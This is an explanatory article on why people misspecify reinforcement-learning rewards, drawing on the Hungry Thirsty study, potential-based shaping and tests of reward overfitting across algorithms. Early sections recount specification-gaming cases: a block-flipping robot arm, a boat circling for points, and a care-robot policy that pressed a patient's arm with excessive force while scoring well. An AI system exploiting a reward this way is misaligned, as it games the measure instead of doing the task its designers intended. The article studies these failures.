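# Why non-specialist reward designers misspecify reinforcement learning objectives

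## What a reward designer has to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. A person writes a reward function, a rule that gives the system a number for each step it takes or each answer it produces. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's behaviour to make the total as large as possible. Engineers train game-playing programs, robot arms and driving software this way. Developers first applied it to large language models at scale in 2022, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

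The algorithm learns from the reward alone, so a condition that the designer forgot to score has no effect on training. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over, which raises that face without any stacking. A fuller rule would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are easy to leave out because people take them for granted when they picture one block resting on another.

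Specialists in reinforcement learning often write faulty rewards, even for simple tasks. Doctors, lawyers and programmers new to the field can now write rewards too, but researchers know much less about how well these groups do it.

### Steps, runs and returns

During training, the system observes its current situation, or state, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state, and the loop repeats. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. One run from start to end is a trajectory.

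Training maximises the return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a power of the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1.

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

For example, suppose a robot has to cross a rough floor to reach a charger. It receives a reward of −1 for each of its first two steps and 10 for the third, which takes it onto the charger.

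| Step | Reward | Discounted at γ = 0.9 | Discounted at γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Return | | 6.2 | −0.4 |

A designer has to specify the discount factor as well as the reward function, because changing it can change which policy is best even when the rewards stay the same. A robot that stands still collects 0 on every step, so its return is 0 at any discount factor. Crossing the floor has a positive return at a discount factor of 0.9 but a negative one at 0.3, where standing still becomes the better policy. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues had participants choose both the discount factor and the reward function.

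Rewards that look sensible individually can also produce the wrong behavior when added up over time. Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every step it spends beside the charger and 8 for docking, which ends the run. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is more than the 8 for docking, so the best policy never docks.

The designer also has to account for chance, because the same policy can produce different trajectories and training maximises the average return. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the tenth averages 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Few people would agree with that ranking. To reverse it without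 changing the other two returns, the designer would have to set the return for a crash below −90, and they can't tell that −50 is too small a penalty without calculating the average.

### The task metric and the training reward

The task metric is the measure of success that the designer cares about. Booth and colleagues define it as a score for a whole trajectory, for instance 1 if the system reached its goal and 0 if it did not. A reward function usually scores single steps, and it can disagree with the task metric.

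The standard textbook advice, which Booth and colleagues quote, is that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved and leave out how to achieve it. They point out that one of the textbook's own examples breaks this rule by including a bonus for exploration. Following the advice requires a metric that a computer can evaluate, and many goals don't have one readily available. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use the example of a car journey. They turn "minimise passenger discomfort" into a satisfaction score, and "minimise collisions" into peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Each substitute differs from the original goal. For example, a car can scrape a parked van at walking pace without any high peak in acceleration. When a system can game individual measures, they recommend using several at once, chosen so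 that a policy could satisfy all of them only by behaving roughly as intended.

Published benchmarks have gaps of this sort too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise the reward code. One resulting policy controlled a simulated care robot that scratches a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's own reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

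### Why designers add intermediate rewards

Where a computable task metric exists, the obvious choice is to use it as the reward, with 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Researchers call such a reward sparse because it is zero at almost every step. At the start of training, the system acts more or less at random. Until a run happens to succeed, every run has a return of zero, and the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy in one direction rather than another. If a task needs ten correct moves in a row, with four options at each move, random play succeeds about once in a million runs. Even then, the single 1 at the end doesn't indicate which moves mattered.

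Designers respond with dense rewards, which the agent receives on many or all steps. They might reward a robot arm for getting closer to an object, then for gripping it, and only then for lifting it. Adding rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it is very common. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of the 11 participants who tuned rewards for a simulated lunar lander settled on dense rewards. Designers seldom have a method for choosing the numbers. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, all specialists, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

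Yang and colleagues observe that every added shaping term is one more thing for a policy to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to exploit because they have fewer parts. The usual example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where the goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible and the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. Krakovna and colleagues recount that this changed the best policy, so the boat went in circles and hit the same blocks again and again. As in the charger problem above, a small repeatable reward added up to more than the large final one.

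### The form of shaping that is safe

There is a way to add intermediate rewards without this risk. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, typically a higher one for states nearer the goal. Whenever the system moves from a state s to a next state s′, it receives, on top of the original reward,

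γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

or gamma times the potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current one. The reason it works is visible in a run of three steps, starting at state 0 and ending at state 3. With each step's bonus discounted in the usual way, the additions sum to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ₀ is left, which depends on the starting state alone. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, with the same result. Every trajectory from a given start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays best. Muslimani and colleagues show that, in tasks without an end, the shaping also preserves the full ranking if and only if all the possibilities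 being ranked share the same distribution of starting states.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded the system for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. With a potential based on distance, the subtraction would have removed the reward for riding closer when the system rode away, so circling would have gained it nothing over any other route.

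Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer can assume more about the task, any other added reward may change the best policy, except for harmless changes such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. So an ad hoc bonus is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. It may do no harm in a particular case, but Booth and colleagues describe ad hoc shaping as typically unsafe.

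The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the designers of the Lego task had added a perfectly chosen potential to their height reward, the arm would have taken less time to learn to flip the block.

### Graders for language models

When the learning system is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is one complete answer. The reward function is a grader, which can be code, a text comparison or a second model that scores the answer. Yang and colleagues find that in many set-ups the only reward comes at the end of the answer, and that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor to 1, so the return is the grade. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for customers of a hosted training service that the company is phasing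 out, gives a short example in which a customer wants a model to output a person's name and email address. The grader compares the name loosely, for a score anywhere between 0 and 1, compares the email exactly, for a score of 0 or 1, and takes the average. An answer with a perfect name and a wrong address gets 0.5, the same as an answer with the right address and a name that scores 0. A customer who plans to send mail to that address may consider the first answer worthless. OpenAI also advises customers to prefer a score that rises gradually over a pass-or-fail mark, for much the same reason that robot designers add intermediate rewards.

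### Who writes rewards

The word "expert" causes confusion in this field. In most studies of reward design it means a specialist trained in reinforcement learning, but the requirements are not always strict. Booth and colleagues accepted anyone who had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in their research, or passed a class that covered it in depth, and some of their experts were undergraduates.

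Programmers new to reinforcement learning can write reward code and run the training, but they have not studied how rewards accumulate into a return. Their mistakes can be very basic. In a small exercise in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), non-experts wrote reward functions for a robot arm working on a cabinet. Two of the functions had a wrong sign and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

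Domain experts, such as dietitians or lawyers, know the task but have no training in reinforcement learning. According to Muslimani and colleagues, the domain expert usually states preferences, constraints or desired outcomes, and a practitioner turns them into a reward function. A domain expert who writes a grader for a hosted service does both jobs.

Most of the controlled evidence concerns specialists, including the 30 people in the main experiment by Booth and colleagues and the 11 practitioners whom Muslimani and colleagues tested. Whether the results apply to anyone else has to be argued, and there are arguments on both sides. The arithmetic of returns is the same for every reward designer, and someone who has never seen it seems unlikely to handle it better than a doctoral student who has. But a dietitian probably knows better than the student what a good diet plan must contain, and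 there is no small reward to collect repeatedly when a grader gives one score to a finished answer.

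## Thirty trained designers and a simple grid task

The most detailed record of people choosing reward numbers comes from Booth and colleagues, who watched 30 specialists each spend an hour on one small task. More than half submitted a reward function that failed to produce the behaviour they wanted in at least some versions of the task. All 30 had some training in reinforcement learning, so such training does not reliably prevent these mistakes.

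### The Hungry Thirsty task

Participants had to train an agent, a simulated creature that lives on a small square grid for 200 steps. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves between squares. At each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only while the agent isn't thirsty, and it removes hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water and ends thirst, but thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each later step. The task metric is the number of the 200 steps on which the agent is not hungry.

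The right behaviour is easy to describe. The agent should drink, walk to the food, eat until it gets thirsty, walk back and start again.

The reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them in square brackets in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. One correct answer is the sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1]. It gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step, so its undiscounted return equals the task metric.

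Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, devised the task to show that the best reward for a learning system can differ from the measure of its success. They had a computer try 3,240 settings of the four reward values on a 6×6 grid, with an agent that lived for 75,000 steps. The best setting was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. It penalises the agent slightly less for being hungry than for being both hungry and thirsty, which makes drinking a little rewarding in itself. The difference, 0.04, had to be about that small, because only a narrow range of values beat the rewards that ignored thirst. Some of the losing settings made freedom from thirst so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough, a mistake that several specialists later made when they set the values by hand.

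### An hour with a notebook

Booth and colleagues recruited 30 participants at four US research universities: 17 doctoral students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and 1 postdoctoral researcher. Each received $40 for a one-hour session. They worked in a programming notebook, where they chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings, including the discount factor. They talked aloud as they worked while an experimenter took notes. Everyone had to train at least three agents, though training the same one three times counted. After 55 minutes they submitted their best configuration, then answered questions for the last five minutes. The researchers would then train an agent from each submission, and promised another $10 to anyone whose agent finished in the top ten.

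During training, the notebook plotted the task metric, the return under the participant's own reward, and a heat map of where the agent spent its time. Afterwards, participants could watch the agent play. A participant with a faulty reward could therefore have seen the return climb while the task metric stayed flat and the heat map darkened around the water.

However, they would have seen this only when the food and water were in diagonally opposite corners. The notebook picked new corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and 4 of the 12 possible placements are diagonal. If all placements were equally likely, a participant who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never getting a diagonal one. The written instructions did tell participants that the corners were random.

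The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid. After watching them struggle, the researchers shrank it to 4×4 for the other 18.

### Checking a reward without training anything

An agent can do badly because its reward is wrong or because the algorithm failed to learn. To tell these causes apart, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which calculates a near-optimal policy from the rules of the task, without trial and error. It starts with a guess at the return the agent can get from each state. It then repeatedly updates each guess, using the reward in that state and the current guesses for the states that can follow, until the guesses almost stop changing.

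The researchers calculated one policy from the participant's reward and discount factor, and another from the sparse reward with a discount factor of 0.99. They tested each policy in 100 runs. If both policies averaged the same number of steps without hunger, the participant's reward counted as valid for that placement of food and water. A participant could therefore fail because of the four reward values or because of the discount factor.

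| | 6×6 grid (12 people) | 4×4 grid (18 people) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest walk from water to food | 5 steps | 3 steps | |
| Valid rewards, adjacent corners | 10 | 15 | 25 (83%) |
| Longest walk from water to food | 16 steps | 9 steps | |
| Valid rewards, opposite corners | 4 | 10 | 14 (47%) |

(An appendix to the study puts the failures in the easy case at six people, where these figures imply five.)

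So at least 11 people wrote a reward that worked when the food was close and failed when it was far away. They missed the condition that the four numbers must make the walk worthwhile at every distance the task can produce. None of the four numbers refers to location, so the designer can't write the distance into the reward and can only work out whether the numbers still favour walking when the walk is long. *LiveTune* (2023), which reuses the task to test a tool for adjusting settings during training, attributes the faulty rewards to wrong assumptions about where the food and water lie relative to each other. Booth and colleagues take the pattern as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a full statement of it.

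A reward fails the test whether it makes the agent miss a few meals or never eat, so some of the 53% who failed the hard case may have failed only mildly. The researchers describe only more serious failures in detail, and write that the resulting policies are often unrecognisable from what the designer intended. The sample is also small, and with 14 successes among 30 people, the true success rate for similar designers could plausibly be anywhere between about 30% and 64%.

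### One reward worked by hand

Participant P23 wrote the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. It looks sensible because the worst situation has the lowest number, the best has the highest, and an agent with one need met gets half as much as an agent with both. Booth and colleagues found that it was valid for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones, where the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water, leaving the agent hungry but not thirsty.

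An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it gets a reward of 0.5 on every step.

Alternatively, the agent can make round trips. It drinks and sets off for the food, with a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty on each step. If it becomes thirsty, it has to turn back, because it can no longer eat. The probability of reaching the food still able to eat is 0.9³, or 0.73, if the food is three steps away, and 0.9⁹, or 0.39, if it is nine steps away. An agent that arrives still able to eat does so ten times on average before thirst returns, then walks back to the water. Averaged over successful and failed trips, the steps of one round trip divide up as follows.

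| Situation | P23's reward | Steps per trip, food 3 steps away | Steps per trip, food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Hungry only | 0.5 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Thirsty only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Whole trip | | 13.7 | 17.1 |

With the food three steps away, the rewards for a trip come to

(3.0 × −0.05) + (3.4 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.5) + (6.6 × 1.0) = 8.5

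Over 13.7 steps, that comes to 0.62 per step, more than the 0.5 for staying. When the food is nine steps away, the same calculation gives 6.6 over 17.1 steps, or 0.39 per step, which is less than for staying.

This rough count ignores discounting, the agent's starting position and the end of the run at step 200. It also assumes that a drink always leaves the agent free of thirst for that step. If thirst can return during the same step, staying is worth about 0.45 instead of 0.5, but the result of the comparison doesn't change at either distance.

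The two policies score very differently on the task metric. An agent making round trips to food nine steps away would be free of hunger on about 45 of its 200 steps, while an agent that stays at the water would never eat.

The 0.5 for being only hungry is responsible. If the other three numbers stay the same, the same count favours walking to food three steps away as long as this number is below about 0.65, and to food nine steps away as long as it is below about 0.3. P23's choice falls between these limits, so the reward passes the easy test but fails the hard one. Either limit would be difficult to guess by looking at the four numbers.

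### Scoring situations instead of sums

Booth and colleagues used thematic analysis to find out how people had arrived at rewards like this one. They wrote a short summary of every statement in the session transcripts, then grouped the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes and then 10 broad ones.

By the study's count, 83% of participants in effect described ranking the four situations from worst to best and choosing numbers to match. Participant P25 ranked being neither hungry nor thirsty highest ("so I'll set that to the max, 1"), ranked being both hungry and thirsty lowest, at −1, and judged freedom from thirst to be better than freedom from hunger. The resulting rewards were [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], and the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever.

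P25's ranking is understandable. An agent that is neither hungry nor thirsty is in the best position, and one that is only hungry is at least ready to eat. But as with the robot waiting beside its charger, the agent may collect more total reward by staying forever in a mediocre situation than by walking a long way to an excellent one. Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would be in each situation. Booth and colleagues conclude that the invalid rewards arose mainly because participants ignored how rewards add up. They add that Knox and Stone had seen a similar habit in people with no training in the field.

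The count used for P23 also works for other rewards from the study. The figures below are average rewards per step.

| Reward | Staying at the water | Trips to food 3 steps away | Trips to food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Best reward found by Singh and colleagues [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| P23 [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
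| P25 [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P28 [−1.0, −0.05, −0.25, 1.0] | −0.05 | 0.24 | −0.21 |

With the sparse reward, walking to the food is the better choice at any distance, because the agent earns nothing until it eats. P23's reward gives −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, the same as the reward that won the 2009 computer search, but its next value is wrong.

P28's reward function fails for a different reason. The agent loses 0.05 a step when it is only hungry, so it can't accumulate reward by staying at the water. But it loses 1 a step when it is both hungry and thirsty, and after walking nine steps to the food, it incurs that penalty on every step back. By this calculation, staying at the water is the better policy. Another participant, P5, noticed the same problem during the session and said the penalty was too large because the agent would incur it on the way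 back to the water. P28 doesn't seem to have made this calculation, and explained the reward for being only thirsty by saying, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value".

P23 gave one of the study's clearest statements about accumulation, warning against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty because the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". P23 added that a negative reward for being both hungry and thirsty makes this worse. Yet P23's own invalid reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], has both features. Perhaps P23 saw the problem too late to fix it, or saw it and judged 0.5 to be small enough. Either way, P23 knew that rewards add up but would have needed a calculation like the one above, or a training run with the food far away, to find the right numbers.

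The evidence that ranking causes invalid rewards is weaker than the percentages may suggest. If 25 of the 30 participants ranked situations and 14 passed the hard test, at least 9 did both. Ranking can still produce a valid reward if the numbers happen to fall in the right range. The researchers drew their conclusion from the transcripts and didn't compare pass rates between participants who mentioned sums and those who didn't. People also don't say everything they think, even when asked to talk aloud. Adding up P23's and P25's rewards supports the conclusion better, because it shows exactly how those rewards fail.

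Knox, who co-wrote the study, asks in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* whether the word "reward" is part of the problem. This is plausible because in ordinary speech a reward is what someone gets for having done well, so it would be natural to give the best situation the biggest one. The study did not test whether a different word would help.

### Shaping out of habit

Ninety-seven percent of the participants shaped their rewards, although every algorithm in the notebook could learn from the sparse reward. Booth and colleagues find it striking that specialists add intermediate rewards even when these are unnecessary.

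Participants had some reason to do so, because the bonus depended on cumulative performance, and the researchers note that rewarding freedom from thirst, or penalising hunger, helps many algorithms learn this task faster. A participant could reasonably have hoped that the agent would eat a few thousand more times early in training. But participants could not use potential-based shaping, because they could assign rewards only to states, not to transitions between states. They therefore had to check for themselves that an intermediate reward did no harm.

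Shaping also made the return harder to interpret. A return of 100 means 100 steps without hunger under the sparse reward, but under P23's reward it could mean 200 steps at the water without eating, or a mixture of eating and walking. The notebook plotted this return next to the true metric, but a rising return was not a sign of progress on the task.

All but two participants tried more than one reward function, and the average was 4.1. Half pointed to a specific error at least once before making a change, as P5 did. Others used rules of thumb, such as P25's "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important", and many switched between approaches. However, among the 22 people the researchers could assess on this, 68% chose a final reward function that performed much worse with at least one standard algorithm than another they had already tried.

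It would be fair to suspect that the notebook encouraged this way of working, with its quick training runs and adjustable numbers. The researchers tried to limit the effect by randomising whether participants had to choose the reward or the algorithm first. Their separate survey of 24 practitioners, nearly all of whom relied on trial and error, suggests that the habit exists outside the laboratory too. These respondents worked in the AI research divisions of two large companies or at two universities, and all had designed a reward function within the past year. Asked how they wrote the first version, 15 said they had used intuition about how the agent would learn and 15 had taken over someone else's reward. Only 10 had started from a performance objective. (They could give several answers.)

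To check a reward, 18 of the 24 respondents watched the agent after training, and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only 2 scored example trajectories, which means writing down a few possible runs and adding up what each would earn. This check catches P23's mistake and takes a few minutes by hand, whereas watching the agent catches it only if the food happens to be far away. Seven respondents had caught an agent exploiting a loophole in their most recent reward. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving, a reason unrelated to whether the reward was correct.

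### How much one small task can show

*Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (Booth, 2024) describes the setting as trivial, which makes the result alarming. The participants had four numbers to set, a correct answer that followed from the instructions, and a live plot of the true metric. Real tasks rarely offer any of these. Booth and colleagues point out that nobody could run their validity test without an agreed metric.

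Other features of the study probably made people look worse at designing rewards than they are. Participants had only an hour, and spent part of it learning the notebook. They worked alone, on a problem they had never seen, for a possible $10. A company team designing a reward for a robot has weeks, has colleagues who can object, and can see when the robot stands still. The four-number format also ruled out some sensible rewards, including any that depended on the distance to the food. So the 53% failure rate is a poor estimate of how often rewards designed in practice are invalid. The study is better evidence of which mistake people make, because the same mistake appears in what participants said and in the numbers they chose.

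All of this evidence comes from one task, Hungry Thirsty, which has a place where the agent can stay indefinitely and collect a reward for meeting a lesser need. Ranking situations is dangerous in tasks with such a place, but it may do little harm in a task where every run is short and ends in success or failure. Muslimani and colleagues also used Hungry Thirsty to test 11 practitioners, because specialists were known to struggle with it, so their study adds participants but not a second task. Designers can also now have a language model write the reward function, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes rewards from such systems as typically far better than human ones.

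The study has no comparison group of people without training in reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much the training helps. The researchers also don't break down the results by experience. If the doctoral students had done much better than the undergraduates, that would be a reason to expect newcomers to do worse still. Equally poor results from both groups would suggest that courses in reinforcement learning teach little about choosing rewards, and that newcomers might be at less of a disadvantage than one would think.

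## Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

A valid reward function can still produce a poor policy, because the algorithm may never find the policy that maximizes it. Designers usually respond by adjusting the reward until their algorithm learns. Booth and colleagues tested rewards with different algorithms and training settings, and found that the rewards' ranking in one case poorly predicted their ranking in another.

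### What counts as overfitting

Booth and colleagues call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and a task a learning context. Let D₁ be the contexts in which a designer tried a reward, and D the full range of contexts that matter. E[M | r, D] is the average task metric of policies trained with reward r in those contexts. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

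E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

Reward r₁ scores higher than r₂ with the algorithm the designer tested, but lower on average across algorithms. Suppose r₁ scores 90 with one algorithm and 10 with another, while r₂ scores 70 and 60. A designer who tests only with the first algorithm will choose r₁, although r₁ averages 50 and r₂ averages 65.

The definition of overfitting comes from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. Washington State University's *Overfitting* page defines a hypothesis as overfitting if some alternative makes more errors on the training data but fewer over the whole distribution. Here, rewards replace hypotheses, and the contexts the designer tried replace the training data.

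This definition is easy to satisfy, because any reward that isn't the best on average counts as overfit if it beats a better one in even a single context. How often this happens and how large the losses are matter more than whether a reward meets the definition. The choice of D also matters, since a company that will only ever use one algorithm loses nothing by choosing r₁. Overfit rewards cause problems for people who change algorithms or reuse someone else's reward, as most of the surveyed practitioners had done. They can also mislead researchers who compare algorithms. If researchers remove a component of an algorithm and the score drops, the component may be useful, or they may have tuned the reward with that component in place.

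### Comparing the rankings

The first experiment used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. After each step, it moves one estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how far the estimate moves. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 reward functions for the food-and-water grid by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values and removing some obviously wrong combinations. They trained ten agents with each reward function, for 2,000 runs per agent, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. The score was the total number of steps without hunger during training, so slow learning lowered the score even if the final policy was right.

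The second experiment used 107 rewards that the study's 30 specialists had written during their sessions, all valid at least for adjacent corners. Booth and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning and with DDQN, PPO and A2C, which use neural networks. DDQN replaces Q-learning's table with a network. PPO and A2C adjust the probability of each action directly and use estimated returns only to guide the adjustment.

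The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of items. Suppose one algorithm ranks three rewards A, B, C and another ranks them B, A, C. Two pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and one pair, A and B, is reversed. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.07 means about 54% of pairs keep their order.

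| Contexts compared | Rewards | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
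| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

PPO and A2C agree the most, which makes sense because they learn in similar ways. Two unrelated rankings of 107 rewards would give a tau beyond ±0.1 about one time in eight, so the smaller values are consistent with either slight agreement or none. Strong agreement between those algorithms is very unlikely.

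However, tau doesn't measure how much better one reward does than another. If many rewards do about equally badly, their order is mostly random, and that alone pulls tau towards zero. Booth and colleagues don't report the tau between two repeats of the same context, which would be a useful baseline.

### Why a reward works in one context and fails in another

The individual cases are more convincing, because the researchers retrained the most extreme ones 1,000 times each. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] (for hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither, as before), agents averaged 47 steps without hunger per run at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 6 at 0.99. The reward is not at fault, because it is [0, 0, 0, 1.1] with 1 subtracted from every number. Every run lasts 200 steps, so the subtraction lowers all returns equally and leaves the best policy unchanged.

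Q-learning may have struggled because its value estimates converge slowly when the discount factor is high. Collecting −1 forever is worth −100 at a discount factor of 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8. If the table starts at zero, each update closes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the gap between the estimate and the true value. With a learning rate of 0.05, closing half the gap takes about 1,390 updates at 0.99 and 69 at 0.8. On a 6×6 grid the table has 864 entries, and 2,000 runs give each entry about 460 updates on average, so at 0.99 many estimates would still be far too high when training ended.

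Another extreme case comes from an invalid specification at a discount factor of 0.5, not a learning failure. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] averaged 50 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and 5 at 0.5. Drinking lowers a hungry agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.1 a step. At 0.5, the extra penalty adds up to nearly 0.1 while the agent drinks and walks five steps to the food. Rewards after those six steps count for at most 1/64 of their value, so even a reward of 1 on every later step would add only 0.03. The best policy at 0.5 is therefore to stay thirsty.

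Booth and colleagues reasonably treat the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm, because people usually choose it to make learning workable. But the discount factor can also change which policy is best, so the first three correlations in the table mix two faults. This mixing doesn't explain the whole result, because the correlation for the learning rate is also low, and the learning rate can't change which policy is best.

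With the network-based algorithms, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] produced an average of 232,055 steps without hunger per training with DDQN and 107 with A2C, over ten trainings. Each training lasted 5,000 runs, so the DDQN agents averaged about 46 of these steps per run and the A2C agents almost none. The A2C agents may have learned to drink, collected 0.2 a step at the water and stopped exploring before they found the food. In 30 further trainings, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The difference was still statistically significant but had shrunk by nearly half.

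The best reward also differed between every pair of Q-learning settings and between five of the six pairs of algorithms, but some rewards did well in many contexts. The next table shows steps without hunger per run when the researchers retested first-round winners with 1,000 trainings. The learning rate is 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99, α = 0.25 |
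|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49 | 54 | 50 | 27 |
| First-round winner at γ = 0.8 | 41 | 44 | | |
| First-round winner at γ = 0.5 | 30 | | 49 | |
| First-round winner at α = 0.25 | 44 | | | 38 |

The reward in the top row matched or beat the other winners at all three discount factors and lost only at the higher learning rate. It is the sparse reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. With PPO and A2C, the sparse reward scored highest of the 107 rewards. On this grid, a designer who wanted one reward for several algorithms could have done well by using the task metric as the reward, but that wouldn't work on a task where random play almost never succeeds.

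### What the 68% measures

Booth and colleagues then tested the specialists' own choices by training agents again on every reward each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. A final reward counted as overfit if any discarded one beat it by more than 20,000 points (four steps without hunger per run) under any of the three algorithms. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid for adjacent corners.

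Participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 1,031. The submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1] multiplied by 100, so its proportions are broadly similar to those of the earlier one. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change the best policy, but it makes DDQN's network predict much larger numbers, which probably explains most of the drop. The submitted reward is also among the nine with the widest gaps between PPO and A2C. It probably did well with one of those two algorithms, perhaps the one P20 was using.

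The 68% figure doesn't quite measure overfitting as the researchers define it. By their definition, the final reward must have been the better one in the designer's own tests but worse on average across algorithms. The count leaves out results from each designer's own algorithm and settings, so it includes people who chose a reward that was bad there too. It also includes people whose reward did worse under any one algorithm, even if it wasn't worse on average.

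Even excellent designers would often fail such a test. Suppose someone tries four rewards and correctly picks the best one for PPO. If the rankings under DDQN and A2C are unrelated to the PPO ranking and to each other, the chance that the same reward also comes first under both is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. In the other 15 cases, a discarded reward would beat it under at least one of those two algorithms, though not always by 20,000 points.

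Luck could add to the number of designers counted as overfitting, because each score is an average of only ten trainings. The DDQN average that fell from 232,055 to about 139,000 moved by more than four times the threshold, with the same reward and algorithm. The researchers had singled out that reward for its extreme scores, so typical swings are probably smaller. Participants tried 4.1 rewards on average, or about nine comparisons each. If each comparison independently had a 12% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, 68% of designers would count as overfitting even if all their rewards were equally good.

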